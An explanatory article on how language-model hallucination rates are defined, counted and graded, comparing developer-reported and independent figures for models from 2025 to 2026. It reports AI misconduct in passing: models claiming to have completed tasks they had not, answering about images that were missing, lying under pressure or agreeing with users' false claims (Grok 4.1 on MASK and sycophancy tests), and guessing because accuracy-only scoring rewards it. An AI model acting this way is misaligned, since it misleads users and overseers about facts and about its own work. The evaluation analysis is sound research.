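# Falling hallucination rates in frontier language models, and what cross-checking between model instances can and cannot catch

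## What counts as a hallucination and how its rate is measured

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a hallucination is a false statement that such a model presents as fact. Hallucinations do harm because they are usually fluent and plausible. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an early theoretical paper on the subject, mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented cases they had believed to be real. Developers reported large falls in hallucination rates for their models of late 2025, and a common way to lower the rate further is to have several runs of a model, or several different models, check each other's answers. How much the newer models and this cross-checking have reduced hallucination depends on what one counts, and the people who publish hallucination rates count quite different things.

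### False compared with what

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the field's use of the word to machine translation, where it first meant a translation unrelated to its source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if that part was true. As models grew more capable, it later came to mean content that is wrong about the world.

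An answer can be a hallucination in the older sense but not in the newer one. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Someone asks where he lives, and the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone testing general knowledge would call it true. Liu and colleagues propose that test designers state which source determines what is true, how much of that source the model could see, and which source prevails if two conflict. A response then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference. A claim that the reference cannot settle counts as unknown.

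In closed-book answering, the model has no search tool or supplied document and relies on what it learned in training. Its answer is correct if it matches the real world, so a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is wrong, because Jon Fosse won it. When the user supplies a document, the answer has to match the document instead. If an article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, a summary stating that revenue exceeded them is a hallucination, even if revenue really did exceed them. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the first kind of error a factuality hallucination and the second a faithfulness hallucination.

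Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives hallucination rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for the top 15 models on Vectara's leaderboard of news summaries, and 22% to 94% for 26 models on AA-Omniscience, a hard closed-book test. It warns that the two scales are not directly comparable. Copying a fact correctly from a page is much easier than recalling an obscure one, so a low rate on a summary test is no evidence of a low rate on a closed-book test.

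A model that works as an agent, clicking through websites or running code, can also be wrong about its surroundings or its own actions. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that says it will press the "Submit" button on a page whose buttons read "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that its earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it had not. OpenAI tested for this by disabling the tools a task needed, or removing the image a question was about, and recording how often the model carried on as if nothing were missing. It reports the results under "deception", separately from its hallucination rates, so a fall in the published hallucination rate does not necessarily mean that an agent's reports of its own work have become more reliable.

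*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as inconsistency with the training data or the user's input, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might answer "Tokyo" when asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is out of date, but under this definition it isn't a hallucination, because it matches what the model learned. The paper separates the two problems because they need different fixes. Teaching a model to decline when unsure prevents invented answers but adds no knowledge, while giving it documents to consult adds knowledge. However, outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained. *HalluLens* itself had to use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. An outdated answer can also mislead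 a user even if it matches the training data. Most published rates are based on truth about the world, or the nearest available reference for it.

### Sampling

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the picks gives the probability of the complete answer. This is why Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, can treat a language model as a probability distribution over texts. Drawing an answer from that distribution is called sampling, and each separate run is an instance. Instances of one model share the same weights, which are the numbers set during training. They differ in their prompts and in the results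 of the random draws.

So two instances can answer the same question differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier preprint by the same group, gives a small example. The researchers asked an open-source model for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this pattern confabulation, a narrower term for cases where a model lacks the knowledge and its answers vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

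Comparing instances can reveal a guess when the model spreads its probability over many answers. If it spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, two instances would agree only about once in 365 tries. But a model can also put 95% of its probability on one wrong date. Three instances would then all give that date 86% of the time, and their answers would look the same as if the model knew the date.

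### One test, several rates

A model abstains when it declines to answer or says it does not know. A single set of results can yield several hallucination rates, depending on how abstentions are counted. SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions described in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Most later tests keep some version of that split.

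If a hypothetical model is asked 100 questions, gets 40 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30, its accuracy is 40%. It is wrong on 30% of all the questions and on 43% of the 70 it attempted. Of the 60 it did not get right, it answered 50% wrongly when it could have declined.

Each of these figures has appeared in print as a "hallucination rate". In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI divided wrong answers on SimpleQA by all questions, and Kalai and colleagues do the same. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), posted a month after the system card, reports the same numbers as the "error rate", next to accuracy and abstention, so that the three add up to 100%. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by the questions attempted, and Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide them by the questions not answered correctly.

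Which of two models has the lower hallucination rate can depend on whether the rate is measured over all questions or only those the model attempted. On a HalluLens test of short questions drawn from Wikipedia, the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined to answer 83% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 4% of the time. HalluLens reports hallucination rates among attempted questions, and the rates among all questions can be calculated from these figures.

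| Wrong answers as a share of | Invented model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30% | 8% | 43% | OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues |
| questions attempted | 43% | 48% | 45% | Bang and colleagues |
| questions not answered correctly | 50% | 9% | 91% | Jackson and colleagues |
| *Accuracy, for comparison* | 40% | 9% | 53% | |

The two real models have nearly the same rate among attempted questions. Among questions they failed to get right, GPT-4o's rate is ten times as high, though it also answered six times as many questions correctly. The rate among attempts is the better guide to how far to trust an answer a model has given. The rate among questions not answered correctly measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, regardless of how often that happens. A model that got 98 questions right and guessed wrongly on the other two would score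 100% on this second measure.

That last rate matters because AA-Omniscience, which comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is among the main independent sources of figures. The test has 6,000 closed-book questions in fields such as law, health and software. Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partially correct ones (such as "25" where the reference is 24.8), *i* for incorrect ones and *a* for abstentions. Then:

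AA hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and the invented model above would score 10. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original comparison. In the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the index is called Net Score and the formula for the hallucination rate is unchanged. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on v1.1 than on the original.

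Subtracting points for wrong answers changes when a model should guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. A guess with probability *q* of being right scores *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average, which is above zero only if *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Under the Omniscience Index *L* is 1, so a model should guess only when it is more than 50% confident. With *L* at 3 the threshold is 75%. Under plain accuracy *L* is 0, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score, which is Kalai and colleagues' main criticism of how the field grades its models.

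The measured rate also depends on the instructions a model receives. Jackson and colleagues tell each model, before every question, that it is better to admit not knowing than to answer wrongly, while Kalai and colleagues gave no such instruction in their baseline run of SimpleQA. Graders also need a rule for what counts as abstaining. Under the AA-Omniscience grading rules, a response in which the model says it doesn't know and then offers two names the answer "could have been" counts as not attempted, even though one of the names is right.

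### Long answers and the models that grade them

A biography or a medical explanation contains dozens of claims, some true and some false, so judging it as a whole loses most of the information. The claim-level error rate is the share of factual claims that are false, and the response-level rate is the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. Suppose a model writes ten answers of 20 claims each, and six of the 200 claims are false. The claim-level rate is 3%. The response-level rate is 60% if the six errors fall in six different answers, and 10% if they all fall in one.

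At a fixed claim-level rate, longer answers have a higher response-level rate. If 3% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer of 20 claims has a 46% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer of 100 claims has a 95% chance. A model can therefore improve its response-level rate by writing less. Bang and colleagues guard against this by also scoring how many supported claims an answer contains, up to a target of 32. The two rates may also count errors of different severity. For answers to ChatGPT users, OpenAI's claim-level figure includes minor and major errors, while its response-level figure counts only responses with at least one major error, so the two need not fall by the same amount from one model to the next.

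Language models check these claims because there are too many to check by hand. In the method described in the GPT-5 system card, one instance of OpenAI's o3 model lists the factual claims in a response that are relevant to the question, writing each as a sentence that stands on its own. For example, it splits two sentences about Barack Obama into six claims, including that he is an attorney and that he served as president from 2009 to 2017. Another instance of o3, with a web browser, then checks the claims in batches of ten. It runs up to three searches per claim and marks each claim true, false or unsure, with links to its evidence. It is instructed not to count an error if the first instance miscopied a claim that was correct in the original response. Bang and colleagues use the same two steps with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which can consult only Wikipedia passages.

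Measuring a hallucination rate also requires a rule for claims the grader cannot confirm or refute. Liu and colleagues would not count them as hallucinations, but Bang and colleagues do in their short-answer test, because every question there has a known answer.

Grading models make mistakes too, and these matter more when hallucinations are rare. For its test on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grading model had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to find more real errors than the people did, though the company was judging its own grader. Bang and colleagues found that their short-answer grader was 96% accurate on whether an answer was correct. That is adequate when models are wrong on 27% to 85% of the questions they attempt, as the models they tested were, but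 much less so at the low rates developers now report. Suppose 2% of claims are false, and a grader catches 80% of them but also marks 2% of the true claims as false. The measured rate would be 3.6%, and more than half of that would come from true claims marked as false.

The published hallucination rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed twice within about a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the model's launch post through its archived versions and found that the rate dropped from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the test setup and the run. Noise of that size is about as large as a 4% rate itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the model's system card did not give the number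 of test items.

Model graders score short answers too. Jackson and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders better than the alternatives they tried. The measured rates therefore depend on one model checking another, which is also how people try to catch hallucinations. A reference answer or a web search makes the check stronger than a second opinion from memory, but doesn't make it independent. If o3 and the model it grades have both learned the same false date, and three searches turn up pages that repeat it, o3 will mark the claim as true and the published rate will be too low.

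## What developers reported for their late-2025 models

OpenAI reported large falls in hallucination rates with GPT-5, which it released on August 7, 2025. The two main parts of GPT-5 are gpt-5-main, a fast model that answers most questions, and gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI compared gpt-5-main with GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking with o3, the models they replaced. It did not rerun these tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that runs extra computation in parallel.

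### GPT-5 with web search

OpenAI's first test used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, which is the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of false claims fell by 65% and the share of responses with at least one major error fell by 78%. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, those shares fell by 26% and 44%. The absolute rates are in the system card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

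| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 12.7% | 4.5% | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| Responses with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 |

Shorter answers explain little of gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3, since it gave only half a correct claim fewer per response. The tradeoff was worse for gpt-5-main, which had a 26% lower error rate than GPT-4o but gave 13% fewer correct claims.

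People have mixed up the two error rates. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter post *GPT-5 Is Here* gives the improvement over GPT-4o as "26% smaller" but cites 11.6% against 20.6%, which are figures for the other rate and show a 44% fall. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), also blurs the distinction. It describes responses as about 80% less likely than o3's "to contain a factual error", without mentioning that only major errors count. With 4.5% of its claims wrong, gpt-5-thinking makes roughly one error for every three responses. If only 4.8% of responses contain a major error, most of its errors must be minor or concentrated in a few responses.

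The second set of tests required long answers. LongFact consists of questions about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, and FActScore consists of requests for biographies of notable people. OpenAI published the share of false claims in two more charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The order used below comes from reading down each of the two columns in the second chart's legend. This reading fits OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 in both settings.

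| False claims | Concepts, browsing on | Objects, on | Biographies, on | Concepts, browsing off | Objects, off | Biographies, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
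| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| gpt-5-main | – | – | – | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |

These are very large improvements over o3, but o3 was a poor baseline. With browsing off, the older GPT-4o had error rates of 0.9% and 1.1% on LongFact, slightly lower than gpt-5-thinking's, and on biographies its error rate was much closer to gpt-5-thinking's than to o3's. So a good part of the fall on these tests seems to come from fixing a problem that o3 had and GPT-4o did not. GPT-4o also did slightly better than its replacement, gpt-5-main, on two of the three tests. OpenAI discusses only the reasoning models in its text about these charts.

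On health questions, by contrast, GPT-5 improved a great deal even without thinking. According to Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores*, the hallucination rate on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations, was 15.8% for GPT-4o and 12.9% for o3, compared with 3.6% for GPT-5 without thinking and 1.6% with it.

### Short questions without search

The gain was much smaller on SimpleQA, which OpenAI ran without web access. Wrong answers fell from 46% of all questions for o3 to 40% for gpt-5-thinking, while accuracy rose only from 54% to 55%. gpt-5-thinking therefore declined to answer about 5% of the questions and o3 almost none, which accounts for most of the drop in wrong answers.

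The error rate in long answers can fall sharply without any gain in knowledge, as it did for the small models. From o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, the rate of false claims in biographies written without browsing fell from 37.7% to 3.7%, while accuracy on SimpleQA dropped slightly, from 24% to 22%. On the biographies, gpt-5-thinking-mini had the same error rate as gpt-5-thinking, although the larger model answered two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions correctly.

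The most likely explanation is that a biography lets the model choose its facts, while each SimpleQA question requires one particular fact. A model that leaves out whatever it is unsure of can write an accurate biography even if it knows fairly little. The grading instructions allow for some omissions by having the grader ignore, when browsing is off, statements such as "no reliable information is available on the web". OpenAI published the number of claims per answer for the ChatGPT prompts but not for these tests, so it is unclear how much the careful models left out.

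A later update seems to have undone the fast model's small gain on SimpleQA. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for the versions before and after. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. The later scores match GPT-4o's in the August card. The difference is small, though. In August, OpenAI had measured 47% wrong answers for gpt-5-main, so two versions of the model from the same month already differed by two points.

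### How much the grader's validation establishes

OpenAI relied on its grader for the ChatGPT prompts even though human raters disagreed with it on 25% of claims, a large share when the rates being measured run from 4.5% to 12.9%. That much disagreement is also hard to explain if the sample of claims was ordinary. Suppose the grader marked 13% of claims as false, about the highest rate in the chart. To disagree with it on 25%, the human raters must have marked at least 12% as false, and more than that if they and the grader marked any of the same claims. So either the raters wrongly marked many claims as false, or OpenAI chose a sample with more doubtful claims than usual, or the raters could give answers other than true and false. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the sample or how it picked the claims.

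This makes the absolute rates uncertain. The comparison between models is more reliable because the same grader checked both. If the grader misses the same share of each model's errors, the percentage fall between models is unaffected. If it finds every error but marks 2% of true claims as false, the real fall from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was about 77%, larger than the 65% OpenAI reported.

The comparison would be unreliable if the grader missed a larger share of the new model's errors than of the old one's. That could happen if most of the false claims gpt-5-thinking still makes also appear in the grader's web search results. OpenAI could have tested for this by reporting the grader's agreement with humans separately for each model, but it gave a single figure. Some bias of this kind probably wouldn't explain all of a 65% fall, but it could more easily explain the 26% fall for gpt-5-main.

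### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 without a hallucination result in its system card. The card, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), covers disallowed content, attempts to get around the model's refusals, and harmful image prompts. Hallucination figures for GPT-5.1 appeared a month later, when it served as the baseline for GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), reports that on a set of ChatGPT queries, responses with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. That reduction holds only with search on, where the share of responses with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. With search off, it fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a relative drop of about 6%. OpenAI ran both models at their maximum reasoning effort, which most users will not be using, and other models graded the responses.

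OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, is more modest, describing GPT-5.2 Thinking as "on par with" its predecessors "(or slightly better)." The first two rows below are chart figures reported in AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows*, and the third comes from Mashable's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025).

| | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
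|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, browsing on | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error, browsing on | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Responses with a major error, browsing off | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

Mashable labels the figures in the last row only as an "average hallucination rate". They are almost certainly response-level rates without browsing, because the launch post gives the same 12.7% for GPT-5.1 as the share of answers with errors when search is off. For GPT-5.2, the two documents differ by about a percentage point, 10.9% against 12.0%.

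With browsing on, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, so part of GPT-5.2's improvement over GPT-5.1 only made up for that decline. GPT-5.2 gave 21% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-5 did. With browsing off, such responses fell more steadily across the three models.

OpenAI also sorted the prompts by topic and found a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing on in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and news. This is presumably the claim-level rate, so the share of responses containing an error could be much higher. Across all prompts, GPT-5.2's claim-level rate was 0.8%, but about one response in 17 contained a major error.

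Some kinds of fabrication became more common. One of OpenAI's deception tests asks models about images that are missing. In August, o3 answered anyway 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. In December, when the prompt demanded a strict format such as a single integer, the rate was 34% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 89% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over admitting that it had no image. This can explain only part of the increase, because the rate still rose from 34% to 54% with looser formats. In real ChatGPT traffic, however, the share of responses that OpenAI's monitors flagged for deception fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2. Deception here includes made-up facts and citations.

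The baseline changes with each release. In May 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, according to AINauten's *OpenAI claims ChatGPT's new default model hallucinates way less*.

### Grok 4.1 and the Claude models

xAI released Grok 4.1 on November 17, 2025. Its launch post, *Grok 4.1* (2025), describes a test on a sample of real information-seeking queries from users, in which xAI counted the claims with major or minor errors. xAI tested the model in non-reasoning mode with web search on, and compared it with the non-reasoning mode of an earlier model, Grok 4 Fast. According to VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate*, the rate fell from 12.09% to 4.22%, a 65% drop, and on 500 FActScore biographies it fell from 9.89% to 2.97%. The launch post has no figures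 for the reasoning mode or for the model without search.

xAI's separate safety document, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), contains no hallucination test but reports two related results. The first comes from MASK, a set of 1,000 questions used to compare what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says without that pressure. Grok 4.1 contradicted its own stated belief 49% of the time in reasoning mode and 46% in non-reasoning mode, up from 43% for Grok 4. The second comes from a sycophancy test in which the user suggests a wrong answer, for example that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. Grok 4.1 went along with the user 19% of the time in reasoning mode and 23% in non-reasoning mode, up from 7% for Grok 4. A model that confirms the nitrogen answer has presented a false statement as fact, so by this measure Grok 4.1 hallucinated more than its predecessor. The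 drop reported in the launch post covers such cases only if users' queries happened to include them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats factual accuracy as part of honesty. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports separate tests on factual questions and false premises, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) also covers honesty. Its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, summarised in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, gives a clearer account of how Anthropic scores such tests. Anthropic ran three sets of short questions without search, graded each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and subtracted the incorrect share from the correct one. On 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, leaving 27% wrong and a net score of about 33.

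### Why these figures do not rank the developers

Anthropic's figures cannot be compared with xAI's, because a net score on closed-book questions cannot be converted into a share of false claims in long answers. OpenAI's and xAI's figures look easier to compare, because both companies used FActScore with search on. OpenAI reported 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking, and xAI reported 2.97% for Grok 4.1.

But gpt-5-thinking reasoned before answering, while Grok 4.1 did not. gpt-5-main would be a closer match, but OpenAI published no FActScore result for it with browsing. OpenAI also published the full instructions it gave its grader, o3, whereas xAI's post does not identify its grader.

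The two companies may also average differently. xAI calculates the percentage of wrong claims in each response and averages those percentages, while OpenAI describes its rate as a percentage of claims. Suppose a model gives one answer with a single claim, which is wrong, and another with 20 claims, one of them wrong. xAI's method gives a hallucination rate of 52.5%, the average of 100% and 5%. Pooling the claims gives two errors in 21, or 9.5%.

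The rates on real user prompts are even harder to compare. xAI sampled only information-seeking queries, while OpenAI used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations in general. Outsiders cannot rerun either test because the prompts are private.

Even OpenAI's own system cards give different error rates for the same model. In August 2025 it reported that gpt-5-thinking, with browsing on, made errors in 4.5% of claims and major errors in 4.8% of responses. In December it reported 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI cautions that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models, but a better or worse model would normally move both rates in the same direction, so the prompts, the grader or the way of counting claims had probably changed as well. The gap between 4.5% and 1.1% is wider than the one between Grok 4.1 and gpt-5-thinking on FActScore.

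## What independent tests found

Independent tests, unlike the developers' own figures, put the same questions to every model under the same instructions. Their results since late 2025 are more mixed than those in the developers' launch posts. The newest models give far fewer wrong answers to hard factual questions and rarely invent academic references. But several still guess on more than half of the questions they cannot answer, and commercial models tested in 2026 invented software package names about as often as those from 2024.

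### AA-Omniscience at its launch

Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions, in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues built the questions with an automated agent running on GPT-5. The agent drew facts from authoritative publications and turned them into questions with one short answer, then rewrote or discarded those that were ambiguous or depended on having the source text. For example, a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law became one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields that account for 44% of US wages.

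The test's questions are meant to be answerable only by an expert. One asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case, and another asks which version of a Python library first accepted an empty list for a particular setting. The team tried the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. Models therefore make errors much more often on this test than on the questions people usually ask.

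Every model worked without search and had instructions to admit when it did not know the answer. Even so, only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the Omniscience Index, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The table shows four of the models. The shares of wrong answers and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the numbers that Jackson and colleagues published.

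| | Accuracy | AA hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy of any model at launch, but GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per hundred questions because it declined less often. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer questions correctly than either, but it ranked first on the index because it guessed less. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but had a better index score.

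GPT-5's result fits OpenAI's own measurements. Out of every 100 SimpleQA questions, gpt-5-thinking failed to answer 45 correctly, and it guessed on 40 of those, or 89%. Artificial Analysis used different questions and invited the model to say when it didn't know, and the rate was still 81%. GPT-5 had improved on long answers, but it still usually guessed when asked for a single hard fact it didn't know.

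GPT-5.1 did better. Jackson and colleagues place it with Claude 4.1 Opus and Grok 4 among the models that combined a lot of knowledge with comparatively little guessing, and it was the most reliable model on business questions. This is consistent with OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-5.1 made fewer major errors than GPT-5 when browsing was off.

How much a model knew was largely unrelated to how often it guessed. Among models of publicly known size, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently guess less. General ability did not help much either. Llama 3.1 405B, which ranks below current leading models on most tests, had a better index than Kimi K2 Thinking, a much stronger reasoning model. Rankings also varied by field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, while Grok 4 led in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh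 in science.

The test has some weaknesses. GPT-5 wrote the questions, so their wording may suit OpenAI's models, although GPT-5 itself did poorly. All the questions are in English, and many come from American and British sources. Each model was tested only once, but chance variation is a smaller worry because the index hardly changed when Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of the models ten times.

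### The same test a year later

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in the same month as the test. It took the top position for accuracy, but its AA hallucination rate was near 88%, even higher than GPT-5's. A model can do well on the index in spite of such a rate, because the rate applies only to the questions it fails to get right:

share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × AA hallucination rate

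A model with a rate of 88% scores above zero once its accuracy passes 47%, because its right answers then outnumber its wrong ones, even though it rarely admits that it doesn't know.

The same arithmetic explains most of the progress since. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort led Artificial Analysis' results, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference is the share of all questions it answered wrongly, about a quarter of GPT-5's share in 2025. But the questions it did not get right made up only 21% of the total, so its AA hallucination rate was about 57% (12 divided by 21).

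If Fable 5.2 had guessed as often as GPT-5 when it could not answer a question, it would have been wrong on 17% of all the questions. If GPT-5 had guessed only as often as Fable 5.2, with no increase in correct answers, it would have been wrong on 35%. Most of the fall in the error rate from 49% to 12% therefore came from answering more questions correctly, and a smaller part came from guessing less. Among Anthropic's own models, guessing does not seem to have fallen at all. Claude 4.1 Opus guessed on about 49% of the questions it could not answer, and Fable 5.2 guessed on slightly more.

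People who ask Fable 5.2 the kind of question on this test benefit either way, since about 13% of its definite answers are wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5. The guessing rate matters when they ask about something more obscure, because a fall in errors that comes from knowledge doesn't carry over to subjects the model knows less about. If Fable 5.2 knew only 20% of the answers in some specialised field and kept guessing at the same rate, it would be wrong on 46% of the questions, nearly as many as GPT-5 got wrong on the original test.

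Google's newer models show that a leading model doesn't have to guess often. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both have an AA hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of any model tested. They can therefore be wrong on at most 4% of all questions, whatever their accuracy. The third-lowest rate, 8%, is from LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, so a low rate does not indicate wide knowledge.

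The Gemini models answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, either because they are more cautious or because they have less knowledge. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three best net scores on the test, the lowest of which is 64. A Gemini model with a 4% hallucination rate and a net score no higher than 64 cannot have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a Gemini 4 model got 60% right, Fable 5.2 would be right on 19 more questions in every hundred and wrong on about ten more. The net score subtracts one right answer for each wrong one, which favours Fable 5.2. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the user would be better off with the Gemini model.

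Other leading models are closer to Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in a November 2026 post, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. An October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, nearly three times that model's rate at medium effort. The amount of reasoning may therefore change how readily a model guesses, so each rate applies to a model at a particular effort setting.

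Accuracy figures from 2025 and late 2026 are not directly comparable, because version 1.1, released in October 2026, leaves out the easiest questions. On the original set, Fable 5.2 would probably have scored above 79%, with about the same guessing rate. That rate depends only on questions the model did not get right, and a leading model would have got nearly all of the removed questions right. GPT-5 would have missed more of them, so it is harder to estimate what its 81% would be on the new version.

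The gain in accuracy did not come from published test questions leaking into training data. Artificial Analysis has made a tenth of the questions public, and a model that had memorised them would do better on those than on the rest. When version 1.1 came out, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points higher on the private questions than on the public ones.

### Invented software packages

Programmers install packages of existing code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes refer to packages that do not exist, which breaks the program and creates a security risk. These hallucinations are easier to grade than most because each package name can be looked up in the registry.

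Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 mentioned software packages that do not exist. On average, 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. About half of the prompts are questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the others.

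| | Invented names, share of package mentions | Responses with an invented name | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 32% |

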